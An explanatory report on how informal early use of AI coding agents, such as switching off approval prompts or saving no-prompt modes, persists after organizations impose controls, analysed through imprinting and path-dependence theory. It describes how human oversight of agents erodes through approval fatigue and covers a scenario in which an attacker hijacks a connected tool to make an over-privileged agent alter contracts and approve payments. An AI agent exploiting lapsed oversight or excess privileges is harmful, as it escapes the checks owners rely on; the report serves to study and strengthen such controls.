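# How Informal Early Use of AI Agents Shapes an Organization's Later Practice

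## The question, and what would count as an answer

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and tools carry them out. Organizations often start using agents before they have written rules for them. Employees install the software, let it work with their own files and accounts, and settle into a routine. Approvals, technical limits and monitoring come later. This report asks how much the early routine still shapes practice once those rules are in place. That is partly a question about software settings and partly a much older question about organizations.

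Suppose a software team's coding agent asks a developer for permission before most commands. The developers soon tire of answering and switch the prompts off, and for a year the agent edits files and runs commands without asking. Then the company issues a policy requiring a person to approve any agent command that changes files or reaches the network. Three months later the prompts may be back on every screen, but the developers may be approving everything without reading it.

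The case is invented, but current products allow every step of it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has permission modes that set which actions it may take without asking a person. The product documentation, *Permission modes*, describes one mode that skips nearly all prompts and safety checks, and advises developers to use it only in isolated environments such as containers. A developer who starts this mode for the first time sees a warning and must accept responsibility for what follows. The software saves that acceptance and skips the warning in later sessions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that two competing products, Copilot CLI and Cursor, also have modes that skip all approvals.

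Developers have an understandable reason to use modes that let an agent approve its own actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 problem reports, 80 of which involved actions approved this way. Without automatic approval, these users would have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

### What an agent is, and whose access it uses

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) distinguishes chatbots, which answer, from agents, which act. An agent works in a loop. The model produces text, the surrounding program reads an action from that text, a tool executes the action, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next step. If asked why a test fails, a chatbot suggests a command and a person decides whether to run it, whereas an agent runs the command, reads the error, edits the code and tries again. The paper's working definition of an agent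 is anything that reaches a language model, runs this loop and has tools of its own, so both a commercial product and a homemade script of a few dozen lines can qualify.

An agent on an employee's laptop usually has that employee's access rights, because it runs under the employee's account. It can open the same files and change the same systems as the employee. Nobody has to issue it a password or grant it a role, so a team can start using one without asking the IT department.

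The same arrangement makes the agent hard to identify afterwards. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the industry how access systems could tell agent identities from human ones, and how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf. Some agents do have their own accounts. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cybersecurity agencies recommend giving every agent a distinct identity. An organization that follows this advice from the start has a list of its agents, which it would otherwise have to compile later by finding the agents already in use.

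### Informal adoption, formal controls and defaults

*Informal adoption* is the use of a tool at work before the organization has approved it or written rules for it. A manager may know about the agent and be pleased with the results, but the adoption is still informal if nobody with the authority to do so has set terms for its use.

*Formal controls* are the rules, approvals, technical limits and monitoring that an organization imposes on use. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, among other things, human approval at decision points, the narrowest permissions the task allows, a list of permitted tools, and logs of what the agent did.

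Some of these controls are much stronger than others. A company can announce its approval policy by e-mail, or its administrators can disable the no-prompt mode through centrally managed settings, which developers cannot override. Written instructions to the agent are weaker than they look. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, they shape what the model tries to do, but the software enforces the permission rules regardless of them. An old practice that continues after an e-mail is therefore much less surprising than one that continues after a technical block.

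A *default* is what happens when nobody makes a fresh choice. It may be a software setting or a team's customary way of doing a job, and the setting can change while the custom stays the same. For example, Anthropic introduced an auto mode for its coding agent, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Developers at first had to switch it on themselves, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* instructed, but by late November 2026 it was the default for ordinary interactive sessions.

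If the developers in the example delete their old no-prompt setting to comply with the new policy, the change means that their next session will normally start in auto mode, where a model does most of the approving. To get the human approval the policy requires, someone has to select manual mode or write rules that force a prompt.

A new default also leaves many old choices in place. If a developer's own settings file names a different starting mode, and no other settings file overrides it, Anthropic's software keeps using that mode. On some plans it offers once to switch, and keeps the old mode if the developer declines. Old settings can therefore preserve cautious habits as well as careless ones. For example, a developer who saved the manual mode a year ago still gets prompts that a new colleague does not.

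### The tool, the way of working and the stored setting

An early practice can leave behind a tool, a way of working or a stored setting, and a control may remove one of these without removing the others.

The tool is the easiest to see and to replace. A company can withdraw the agent its developers picked for themselves and buy another with better logging. But developers who are used to working uninterrupted may keep that habit by looking for a setting in the new product that turns interruptions off, and several products have one.

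A way of working is what people routinely do and expect: how much they hand over, how closely they check it, and how fast they think a task should go. Bringing back approval prompts does not make people pay attention to them again. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

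Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and found a similar looseness. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster.

Habits of this kind may belong to individual developers rather than to the organization, and leave when those developers do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of task accounted for only 2.1%. But the analysis did not separate developers from their employers, so some of what looks like personal style could be workplace custom.

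A stored setting can keep an early choice in effect even when no habit does. When a developer answers a prompt for a command, such as one that installs a package, with "Yes, and don't ask again," Claude Code normally writes a rule to a file that applies to the developer's later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Teams can also share permission settings through version control, the system that distributes their code, so a rule can reach people who joined after someone wrote it. Blocking the no-prompt mode does not by itself delete these rules. The team in the example could return to manual mode in good faith and still see no prompt for a command that somebody approved in the first week.

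Finding out whether each of these has survived requires a different kind of check. An inventory can show that a tool is gone, and a settings file can show what the agent may do without asking, but neither shows whether anyone reads the prompts.

### A test for persistence

*Persistence* here means the survival of an early tool, way of working or setting after a control that should have changed it took effect. A case has to meet four conditions to count:

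1. The practice began before the control.
2. The control applied to the practice.
3. The practice was still there after the control took effect.
4. A team choosing afresh under the control would not have chosen it.

Suppose security staff inspect the team's machines three months after the policy and find that half still have the no-prompt mode saved as the starting mode. The developers saved it in the year before the policy, the policy plainly covers it, and it is still in use. If comparable teams that began work after the policy run their agents with prompts on, the setting meets all four conditions.

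The team's continued use of the same agent does not count as an answer, because the policy regulates how developers use the agent and was never meant to remove it, and a new team might well pick the same product.

The way of working is harder to judge. If the prompts are back and the developers approve everything unread, a lack of scrutiny has survived from before the policy. Only the clicking is new, because the prompts were off then. Whether the control applied to the lack of scrutiny depends on the policy's wording, since approving actions unread breaks a policy that requires review but complies with one that requires only approval. A new team might also drift into the same behavior within weeks, in which case the old team's history explains very little.

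The test also excludes cases that are easy to mistake for persistence. One is a practice that people keep because it is good. For example, a team may have always let its agent run harmless read-only commands without asking, and the people who wrote the policy would allow the same today. Another is an old practice that continues where no control ever applied, such as on a contractor's laptop that the company doesn't manage.

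The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance contains a scenario close to this. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to finances, e-mail and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at first deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's excessive privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The old permissions make the damage possible, but the organization granted them officially, and no later control required anyone to withdraw them. The scenario shows what can happen when permissions are never reviewed, which is a different failure from introducing a rule that doesn't change practice.

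The test also excludes new failures that earlier habits didn't cause. If a developer hired after the policy misreads a prompt and approves a destructive command, the company has a problem with its prompts or training. It would have the same problem if the team had never used an agent informally.

The main difficulty is comparing early teams with teams that start fresh. New teams find approval prompts as tiresome as old teams do, so a practice that breaks the policy may have a current cause rather than an early one. Experience also complicates the comparison. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on Anthropic's own usage data, reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. A team that started early would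 therefore have had more time to loosen its supervision even if it had started with rules. A fair comparison would match early and late teams on experience, tool and kind of work.

Records of past approvals cannot replace that comparison. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which Salerno and colleagues cite as a sign of approval fatigue. They advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. The approval rate is equally weak evidence of bad habits, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. It is often impossible even to see what agents did, as only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing agent actions.

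### The evidence available

No known study follows the same organizations' agent practices from before controls were introduced to after. Each survey of developers covers a single point in time, so it can show that people approve actions without looking at them, but not when the habit began or whether it came from the period before controls.

The nearest evidence concerns chatbots. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. Participants described unapproved chatbot use that began before the official policies and tools and continued after them. One said that people were already using ChatGPT when the policies came, and that "the inertia of that has continued." This is evidence for the first three conditions, at least where the policies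 covered the use. It is unclear whether the fourth is met, because participants also said that staff stayed with public tools where the approved ones were lacking, and a newcomer would have the same reason to use them.

None of the interviewees reported unapproved agents. This is weak evidence that there were none, since senior staff may not know what runs on a developer's laptop, but it means the study cannot show what becomes of early agent practice. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues list research that follows organizations over time as future work.

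An answer therefore has to come from several partial sources. Organizational theory gives reasons to expect early practices to persist. Organizations may keep features they acquired in a short formative period (imprinting), or repeated use may make a practice too hard to abandon (lock-in). Unapproved IT systems, personal phones at work and cloud services have already gone from informal use to formal control, and there are records of what changed. The early AI cases are more directly relevant but cover much less time. Agents choose their own next action, unlike phones or storage accounts, so the history of those technologies is a guide to agents only where the same mechanism is at work.

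## Imprinting, and the short period after a new tool arrives

In *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organizations often keep features from the period when their kind first appeared. One of his examples was the building trades, which formed as separate crafts in preindustrial cities and still divided their work by craft long after factories had organized theirs differently. Later researchers named this imprinting, after the biological term for how a newly hatched gosling attaches itself to the first moving thing it sees.

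Stinchcombe gave three possible reasons why an old form lasts. It may still be the most efficient one available, traditions and vested interests may protect it, or the organization may face too little competition to need a better one. Only the last two could explain a practice that passes the test for persistence, because a new team would also choose the most efficient practice, which means it fails the test's fourth condition.

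*Imprinting*, a 2013 review by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik of the research that followed, defines imprinting as a process with three parts. An organization goes through a short sensitive period in which it is unusually open to influence. During that period it takes on features that reflect its surroundings, and it keeps them even when those surroundings change considerably. By this definition, a habit is not an imprint if the team could have picked it up at any time, or if it disappears with the conditions that produced it.

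A team with a new coding agent might start with no written rules, a prompt every few seconds and a manager impressed by the speed. If imprinting is at work, those conditions shape the team's habits with the agent in the first weeks or months, and the habits persist after the company writes a policy.

Marquis and Tilcsik apply the idea of imprinting to whole organizations, to parts of them such as jobs and routines, and to individual people. A developer could learn to work with agents at a company that had no rules for them, then bring those habits to a company that had always had rules. The second company would then have some informal practice even though it never went through an informal period itself.

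They also distinguish imprinting from path dependence. Imprinting is the lasting effect of the conditions during one short period. In path dependence, a small and partly accidental beginning grows in importance through a chain of later events, because each repetition makes it harder to change course.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about agents. Suppose two teams both started before the policy, and one has used its agent every day while the other has used its agent a few times a month. If path dependence is the main cause, the daily users should find it much harder to change. If imprinting is the main cause, the two teams should behave alike, and both should differ from teams that started after the policy.

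### Founders' models in Silicon Valley

Some of the most detailed figures on imprinting come from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of young technology firms in Silicon Valley. According to *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), researchers first visited most of the firms in 1994 and 1995, when the typical firm was six years old. They asked a founder what organizational model, if any, the founder had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present.

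Two researchers then classified the answers by what was supposed to keep employees at the firm, how the firm would choose them, and what would coordinate their work. The categories allowed 36 combinations, but many answers fell into five. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) compared the founder's model with the chief executive's in 156 firms.

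| Founder's model | What keeps employees | Basis for hiring | What coordinates work | Firms founded on it | Firms that still had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
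| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| None of the five | Varied | Varied | Varied | 70 | 48 |

In 94 of the firms (60%), the founder and the chief executive fell into the same category. Of the 86 firms that began with one of the five models, 46 still had it. Hannan and colleagues also give a stricter count, in which 49% of all the firms had changed. That figure is probably higher because a firm could change and still match none of the five. Early models were therefore durable, but around half did not last the few years between founding and interview.

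Much of the durability may have come from founders who were still in charge. Among the firms that supplied staff turnover data, Baron and colleagues found that 57% of those still led by a founder had not changed their model, compared with 23% of those with a different chief executive. Imprinting is supposed to outlast the people who were there at the time, so a firm whose founder stays on and holds the same views is a weak test of it. The same caution applies to agents, since the developer who switched off the prompts in the first week may still be on the team.

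The founder's original model helped to predict how much management and administration a firm had years later, while the current chief executive's model did not. This suggests that early arrangements can outlast the ideas behind them. It also makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their memories to fit the present, because in that case the chief executives' descriptions of the present should have predicted the firm's current structure better than the founders' memories did.

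### What it cost to change

In the 101 firms for which Baron and colleagues had annual turnover figures, an average of about 13% of employees left each year. Turnover was higher the more a firm's model had changed, even after the researchers controlled for the firm's age, size and changes of chief executive. Their regressions used the square root of turnover. Converted back to percentages, the simplest of them implies that about 7% of employees would leave each year in a typical firm with an unchanged model, and about 21% in one whose model had changed in all three respects.

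Long-serving employees seem to have left in the largest numbers. For each way the model had changed, the share of employees with five or more years at the firm was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about five points higher. The researchers treat these figures as exploratory. If the figures are right, some firms may have dropped an old way of working partly by losing the people who were used to it.

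The researchers could not tell when each firm had changed its model, so high turnover may sometimes have led to the change. The study of failures is stronger on this point because it relates changes that had already happened to later outcomes. Hannan and colleagues tracked 154 firms until June 2001, and 28 failed. Firms that had changed their model failed at about three times the rate of otherwise similar firms that had not. Bringing in an outsider as chief executive had no appreciable effect on the failure rate.

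Costs of this size would give any organization a reason to leave early arrangements alone, but they probably don't apply to agents. Hannan and colleagues argue that changing the model was dangerous because employees saw it as part of the firm's identity. They repeat an older example about universities, which replace textbooks all the time but would find it extraordinarily difficult to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training. They add that firms regularly change their production processes without damaging their identity.

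Changing an agent's permission mode is much more like replacing a textbook than rewriting a curriculum. A company that brings back approval prompts may annoy its developers, but few of them will conclude that they now work for a different kind of company. But if a team regards working without approval as part of the job, the policy would affect the relationship between the firm and its staff, and the Stanford results would be more relevant.

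### How early habits reach later employees

The Stanford figures show how often founders' models lasted, but not how later employees came to share them. *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting* (Becker, 2025) traces this process at Zeiss, a German manufacturer of optical instruments, using company archives from 1846 to 1990. The founder and his business partner each had ideas about how the firm should work. Becker found that early decisions, teaching, personal example and formal rules made these ideas lasting features of the firm's structure, behavior and products.

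All four routes are possible in a team with a coding agent. Somebody decides in the first week what the agent may do without asking. An experienced colleague teaches a new one how to set it up, and the new colleague sees that nobody reads the prompts. Later, somebody writes the team's usual practice into its guidelines. The habit can continue after the person who started it leaves, and newcomers may never learn that anyone made a decision.

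The role of formal rules at Zeiss matters most for this report. A formal rule can come from the informal practice it governs. The people who write a policy on agents often have to ask the early users how agents work, and may write down what those users already do. The early practice then survives because the rule requires it. This fails the test for persistence, since the rule was never meant to change the practice, but the early period has still shaped what everyone does afterwards.

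Zeiss is a single firm that lasted for well over a century. Firms founded at the same time that soon closed left fewer records and attract fewer historians. Some of their founders may have taught just as diligently, so the history of Zeiss is not enough to estimate how often such teaching has a lasting effect.

The Stanford study has a similar survivor bias, but its direction is easier to work out. The sample included only surviving firms with at least ten employees. If changing the founder's model was as dangerous before the study began as it was afterwards, many firms that changed early would have disappeared before they could be sampled. Firms that kept the model would then be overrepresented, and the 60% figure would be too high.

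Surveys of people who use agents can go wrong in the same way. They leave out teams that stopped using agents after losing important files to an unsupervised one, or because they found the prompts too tiresome. The developers who remain had early habits that were at least tolerable, so the surveys will make early habits look more durable than they generally are.

### Imprints that fade, and imprints that people replace

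An early fit between two parts of an organization can be lost when only one of them changes. *Inertia and Change in the Early Years* (1996), an earlier article on 100 of the Silicon Valley firms, reports that founders' employment models and business strategies matched well at the start, but that the match deteriorated over time because the employment models changed. With agents, the work may change while the settings stay the same. A team might reasonably let an agent run freely on a throwaway prototype, then keep that arrangement when the prototype becomes the product customers use.

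Later experience can also cover an imprint without removing it. Marquis and Tilcsik allow for an organization to have several sensitive periods, each of which can leave a mark. Later work, such as *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, calls these layers sedimented imprints. A team that has lived through an informal year, a strict policy and a change of product may have habits from all three. For example, it could log every action because of the policy but still never look at the logs.

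Organizations also replace early arrangements on purpose, and one such change in the Stanford data resembles the arrival of an agent policy. The researchers' engineering and bureaucracy models differ only in that the first coordinates work through colleagues monitoring one another and the second through formal procedures. Of the 49 firms founded on the engineering model, 12 had moved to bureaucracy by the time of the interviews.

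Such moves tended to raise turnover. But Baron and colleagues reported lower turnover in firms that moved to bureaucracy from the engineering model, or from no clear model, than in the only firm that moved from the star model. With just one firm on that side, the comparison is weak. The 12 firms are better evidence that informal control by colleagues can give way to formal procedures while a firm is still young. They do not show whether employees followed the new procedures, because the researchers classified what chief executives said they had in mind rather than what people did.

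### A new tool in an old firm

All these studies concern influences from a firm's founding, but AI agents usually arrive in firms that have existed for years. A bank that gives its programmers a coding agent already has security rules, job descriptions and a code review procedure, and the agent has to fit in with them. A tool may not be able to shape an established bank the way a founder shapes a company of ten people.

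The definition of imprinting allows for sensitive periods after an organization's founding, but this is useful here only if the arrival of a tool starts one. The best evidence that it does is three decades older than AI agents. In *Windows of Opportunity*, Tyre and Orlikowski (1994) studied how people in three manufacturing and service organizations adapted new process technologies, meaning those that support the production of goods or services.

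Tyre and Orlikowski found that users explored and modified a new technology during a short window just after its introduction. As users gained experience, their work with it became routine and they changed it much less. Problems still unsolved by then often became part of normal practice. Most earlier research had assumed that users adapt a technology gradually as they learn.

*Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations* (1993), an article for managers, reports that effort and attention fell dramatically after the first few months of use. People came to take the technology and the habits around it for granted, and built both into standard operating procedures. They then turned to their regular production work, and adaptation largely stopped until something drew their attention back.

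This answers much of the objection, because a short formative period followed the arrival of a tool without anyone founding a firm. It also gives a rough idea of timing. The developers in the software team example had worked without prompts for a year when the policy arrived. If agents follow the same pattern, the team had stopped experimenting long before that. A policy in the second month would have reached people who were still deciding how to work.

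In Tyre and Orlikowski's account, people stop adapting a technology because their work has become routine and their attention has moved elsewhere. Adaptation may therefore not last longer with agents, even though they are easier to adapt than most production equipment. A setting that a developer can change in seconds will still stay the same if nobody thinks about it.

A more serious limit is that the research describes what users do when left alone. It shows that they stop making changes to a technology on their own initiative, but not that they carry on as before when someone tells them to change. A new policy might be just the kind of event that makes people reconsider how they work. The window therefore explains quite well why an informal practice lasts until a control arrives, but it is much weaker evidence that the practice will survive the control.

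The use of agents also does not seem to settle completely. The survey by Salerno and colleagues and Anthropic's usage data both suggest that supervision loosens over time. If practice had settled after a few months, this loosening should have stopped. Organizations may form an early habit of not thinking about supervision, and the amount of supervision may keep falling as a result.

### What reopens a settled practice

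Tyre and Orlikowski found that adaptation came back in bursts. Some followed what they call discrepant events, which don't fit what people have come to expect. Others began when users discovered something new about the technology. For a team with an agent, a discrepant event might be the agent deleting a folder that nobody had backed up, and a discovery might be that the agent can fix failing tests overnight.

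Managers can also use this pattern. These bursts appeared in Tyre and Orlikowski's data from European and US firms, and also in several leading Japanese organizations. *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations* reports that the Japanese managers differed in actively exploiting the alternation between short periods of change and longer periods of routine use.

People may keep a bad practice even when they know it is bad. In *Time to Change*, Staudenmayer, Tyre and Perlow (2002) combined three field studies of technology-intensive organizations in which people knew about a problem but had not solved it. In all three, change came only after an event disturbed the daily rhythm of work. The researchers call such a disturbance a temporal shift because it alters how a group experiences time.

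They propose that a temporal shift triggers the change, supplies resources for it, coordinates the people involved, and serves as a credible sign that change is necessary. Suppose an outage takes away a team's coding agent for a week. The developers have to work differently immediately, and some have spare hours to go through the old permission rules. Because the outage affects everyone at the same time, they can agree on new rules together. After a week without the agent, they can all see that they had come to depend on it.

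This fits surveys in which many developers say that, when prompted for approval, they approve actions without reading them. A training course that tells them to be careful would repeat what they already know, without changing the pace of work that makes them careless.

The three field studies all ended in change, however, so they cannot show how often people go through a disruption and then return to their old ways. IMIT's more recent *Time for Change* has the same weakness, because it describes a large construction project in which temporal shifts helped to bring in digital working methods. A study of how reliably disruptions reopen a practice would have to start from the disruptions and count how many led to no change.

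### Whether a new model reopens the period

AI developers release new models every few months, which is about as long as the initial period of experimentation in the organizations Tyre and Orlikowski studied. Users of agents might therefore never reach the long stable period that followed in those organizations. Each release would give a team a reason to experiment again, and early habits would have little time to become fixed. But a release might change only the model, while the team keeps the same permission mode, instructions and way of clicking through prompts. No known study has measured which of these happens.

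The work on temporal shifts suggests that whether a new release changes a team's practice depends on the release. When a model does the same tasks slightly better, the developer still opens the same program in the morning and approves the same kinds of action. But if a model can work alone for hours, the developer is no longer there to answer a prompt every few seconds, so the team has to decide again what the agent may do without asking and who checks the result.

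Changes to the software around the model can have the same effect, but they may not reach everyone. For example, Anthropic's switch to auto mode could disrupt the routine of a developer who relied on the old default, but not that of a colleague who had saved manual mode as their setting.

A team that reconsiders its practice after a new model is released won't necessarily make it safer. It may well decide that the new model should have more freedom, and remove the checks it still had. Imprinting implies that the conditions at that moment matter. If the company already has a policy, suitable settings and someone who looks at the logs, these may shape the new practice, so a release could be a good time for a review. If developers get the new model before anyone has considered it, they may start another informal period under a policy written for a less capable agent.

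Researchers could test this using the dated edit histories of teams that share their agent's permission rules and instructions through version control, as many already do. If Tyre and Orlikowski's pattern holds for agents, edits should be frequent in the first few months, then rare, with bursts after accidents and discoveries. Researchers could also compare releases to see whether those that change people's daily work lead to more edits than others.

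The edits would not show how closely developers supervise the agent. Researchers would also need to know how long developers take to approve a prompt and how often they refuse.

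## Path dependence: how repeated use makes a practice costly to leave

A team whose coding agent has run without approval prompts for a year may have come to depend on working that way. Its developers may have written scripts that start the agent at night, and its manager may have promised delivery dates that leave no time for approving commands. Going back to prompts would now be much harder than in the first month. If the team keeps the practice because of this growing difficulty, the explanation is path dependence rather than imprinting.

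Economists call the cost of moving from one tool or practice to another a switching cost. It includes the time people need to relearn their work and the expense of replacing whatever no longer fits. When people depend on one another, it also includes the effort of getting them all to switch. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railways, which have to rebuild their lines and coordinate with connecting railways to change track gauge.

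Path dependence requires that the advantage of staying with a practice grow as people use it. A switching cost alone is not enough, because almost every practice has one.

### How a small lead decides later choices

An option has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur published a simple model of this in 1989. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. After that, small inducements to individual drivers would probably not get them to switch.

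In the model, two kinds of user choose between two options. Suppose the users are developers joining a large company, who can run their agents with or without approval prompts. Half prefer to work with prompts and half prefer to work without them. Each developer values their preferred option at 10 and the other at 8. Each developer who has already adopted an option adds 0.5 to its value, perhaps because there is one more colleague to ask for help. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

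The first developer follows their own preference, which is worth 2, the same as four adopters. Once one way of working leads by more than four adopters, even developers who prefer the other way choose it, because its base value of 8 plus a lead worth at least 2.5 is more than the 10 they get from their preferred way. Every later developer then makes the same choice and increases the lead, which is called lock-in.

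Until that point, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, as if by coin toss. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes the threshold as an absorbing barrier, meaning that the lead cannot be reversed once it gets there. Here the barrier is a lead of five in either direction, assuming that developers who would benefit equally from either option choose the one they naturally prefer. This random walk takes an average of 5 × 5 = 25 steps to reach a barrier, so the choice typically closes after a few dozen adopters. One time in sixteen, the first five developers all have the same preference and the choice closes with the fifth.

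Nobody could predict the winner from the developers' preferences, because it depends on the order in which the developers arrive. Arthur calls this kind of process non-ergodic, meaning that small early events do not average out as the number of adopters grows. If adopters added no value to the way of working they chose, the same developers would split about equally between the two.

### A control that arrives late

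Suppose the company now wants prompts and discourages working without them, for example by requiring a written justification for each such session. In the model, this control can be a penalty subtracted from the value of working without prompts.

If neither way of working is ahead, a penalty above 2 is enough to make the next developer who prefers working without prompts choose to use them. If working without prompts is 20 adopters ahead, it is worth 20 to that developer (10 plus 0.5 for each adopter in the lead), while using prompts is worth 8, so the penalty has to exceed 12. Each further adopter raises that threshold by 0.5, so with a lead of 100 the penalty would have to exceed 52.

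With a lead of 20, a penalty below 8 changes nobody's choice. Between 8 and 12, newcomers who like prompts choose them again while the others do not, so the outcome is open again. Above 12, every newcomer chooses prompts. Arthur similarly concluded that when a government subsidizes an option that has fallen behind, a small subsidy does not bring it back and a large one drives out the leader. He thought that a government with a clear favorite should tilt the process toward it at the start.

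This is a reason for a company to introduce controls early, when mild ones can still work. If a mild penalty changes nothing, developers may still have little or no preference for working without prompts, and do so because their colleagues do.

### What the model assumes

In Arthur's model, users arrive one at a time, in random order, and must immediately choose between two options. They know what each option is worth today but ignore what later users will do. Nobody owns or promotes either option. Each user chooses once and keeps that choice, and each option gains value at a steady rate without limit.

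Few of these assumptions hold for agents. A developer can change a permission mode in seconds, and vendors promote particular modes by making them the default. The model also doesn't directly cover people who have already adopted a practice, since they never choose again. Including them requires a switching cost. If that cost is 3 for relearning and rewriting, and an existing user now gets the full value of the 20-adopter lead, the penalty has to exceed 15 instead of 12.

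Lock-in is also less certain if returns level off. If each way of working stops gaining value after its third adopter, it can gain at most 1.5. A preference is worth 2, so all developers follow their own preference and both ways stay in use. If the gains stop after 20 adopters, an early lead can still decide the outcome, but the penalty never has to be much above 12, however long the company waits. Learning to use an agent's settings probably levels off fairly soon, because the amount to learn is limited, but a collection of scripts that depend on those settings could keep growing for years.

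The result changes even more if everyone switches together. Suppose 20 developers all work without prompts, and the value of each option depends on how many people use it now. A developer who switches alone loses the benefit of doing what colleagues do, but if all 20 switch at once, they keep it. For those who prefer working without prompts, the value falls from 20 to 18, so a penalty just above 2 for staying is enough to make them willing to switch. Those who prefer prompts gain 2 without any penalty.

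An employer can order everyone to move together, while the drivers on Arthur's island would need a government to do so. But moving together preserves only the value a practice has because other people currently use it. If the developers' added value came from a year's practice in working without prompts, they would lose it whether they moved alone or together.

### From a first choice to lock-in inside an organization

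The users in Arthur's model compare payoffs, but people in organizations also repeat a practice because of emotion, bias or office politics. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) adapted the theory to organizations in *Organizational Path Dependence* and divided the process into three phases.

In the preformation phase, the options are fairly open, although existing rules and culture already favor some of them. A team might use its new agent sometimes with prompts and sometimes without. Then one developer leaves the agent running overnight without prompts and shares the script for doing so. If others copy the script and build on it, the formation phase has begun. Each repetition makes the practice more attractive and the alternatives less so, but the team could still switch to another practice.

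In the lock-in phase, one pattern dominates, and even newcomers adopt it. Sydow and colleagues expect organizations to keep some freedom, which they compare to a corridor within which people can vary the practice without leaving it. A careful developer on the team might still check any command that touches customer data but never consider turning the prompts back on for everything else.

The theory names four mechanisms that can drive the formation phase. The examples of agent use below are hypothetical.

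*Coordination effects* arise because people work together more easily when they follow the same rule. Suppose a team lets its agents run overnight and reviews the results at nine every morning. A developer who insists on approving each command has nothing finished to show. Working differently becomes more awkward as more colleagues follow the routine.

*Complementarity effects* arise when practices are worth more together than separately. An agent that runs without prompting its users is more useful to a team that also has automated tests to catch its mistakes and a scheduler to start it at night. If the team brought back the prompts, the agent would be slower, and the scheduled jobs would stop at the first prompt because nobody would be there to answer it.

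*Learning effects* occur when people get better at what they do often. After a year, the developers may be very good at writing instructions for an agent to work unattended overnight, but no better than beginners at supervising one step by step. Supervision would feel slow to them partly because they have never practiced it.

*Adaptive expectation effects* come from people's beliefs about what others will do. A new developer who assumes that everyone works without prompts may do the same to avoid looking slow. Managers who expect a feature to take one day may set deadlines that only an unsupervised agent can meet, and the team's success then confirms the expectation.

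These mechanisms differ in how easily a company can reverse them. According to Sydow and colleagues, people who follow a rule to coordinate with others are more likely to change when they are certain others also prefer the new one. Skills are harder to deal with because they don't transfer easily, and the organization may have to subsidize the new practice until people catch up. Managers have formal authority over both, but Sydow and colleagues think orders alone will usually fail because informal processes continue despite them.

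They also exclude much of what people loosely call path dependence. A large past investment or a set of practices that fit together well qualifies only if some feedback makes leaving progressively harder. Their 2020 paper, *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, calls path dependence "more the exception than the rule."

The later article also distinguishes lock-in, an organization's loss of the ability to change, from the harm it may do. The harm comes when circumstances make a once useful practice damaging, which Sydow and colleagues call a rationality shift. A team could be locked in to working without prompts on a harmless prototype and notice only when the prototype starts handling customers' payments.

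### Typewriters and the claim of a wrong choice

The best-known example of lock-in is the layout of the typewriter keyboard, and economists still disagree about whether it did any harm. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington took over the machine in 1873 and completed the layout. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines soon avoided the jamming problem, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

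David attributes QWERTY's spread to touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. A typewriter was now worth more to an employer if typists knew its layout. As more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave typists more reason to learn the layout. Rearranging a typewriter's keys cost less than retraining typists, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

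Something similar may be happening with agents, since it costs a software company little to add a mode for developers who are used to skipping approvals. But the comparison is limited, because touch typing takes much longer to learn than clicking "approve".

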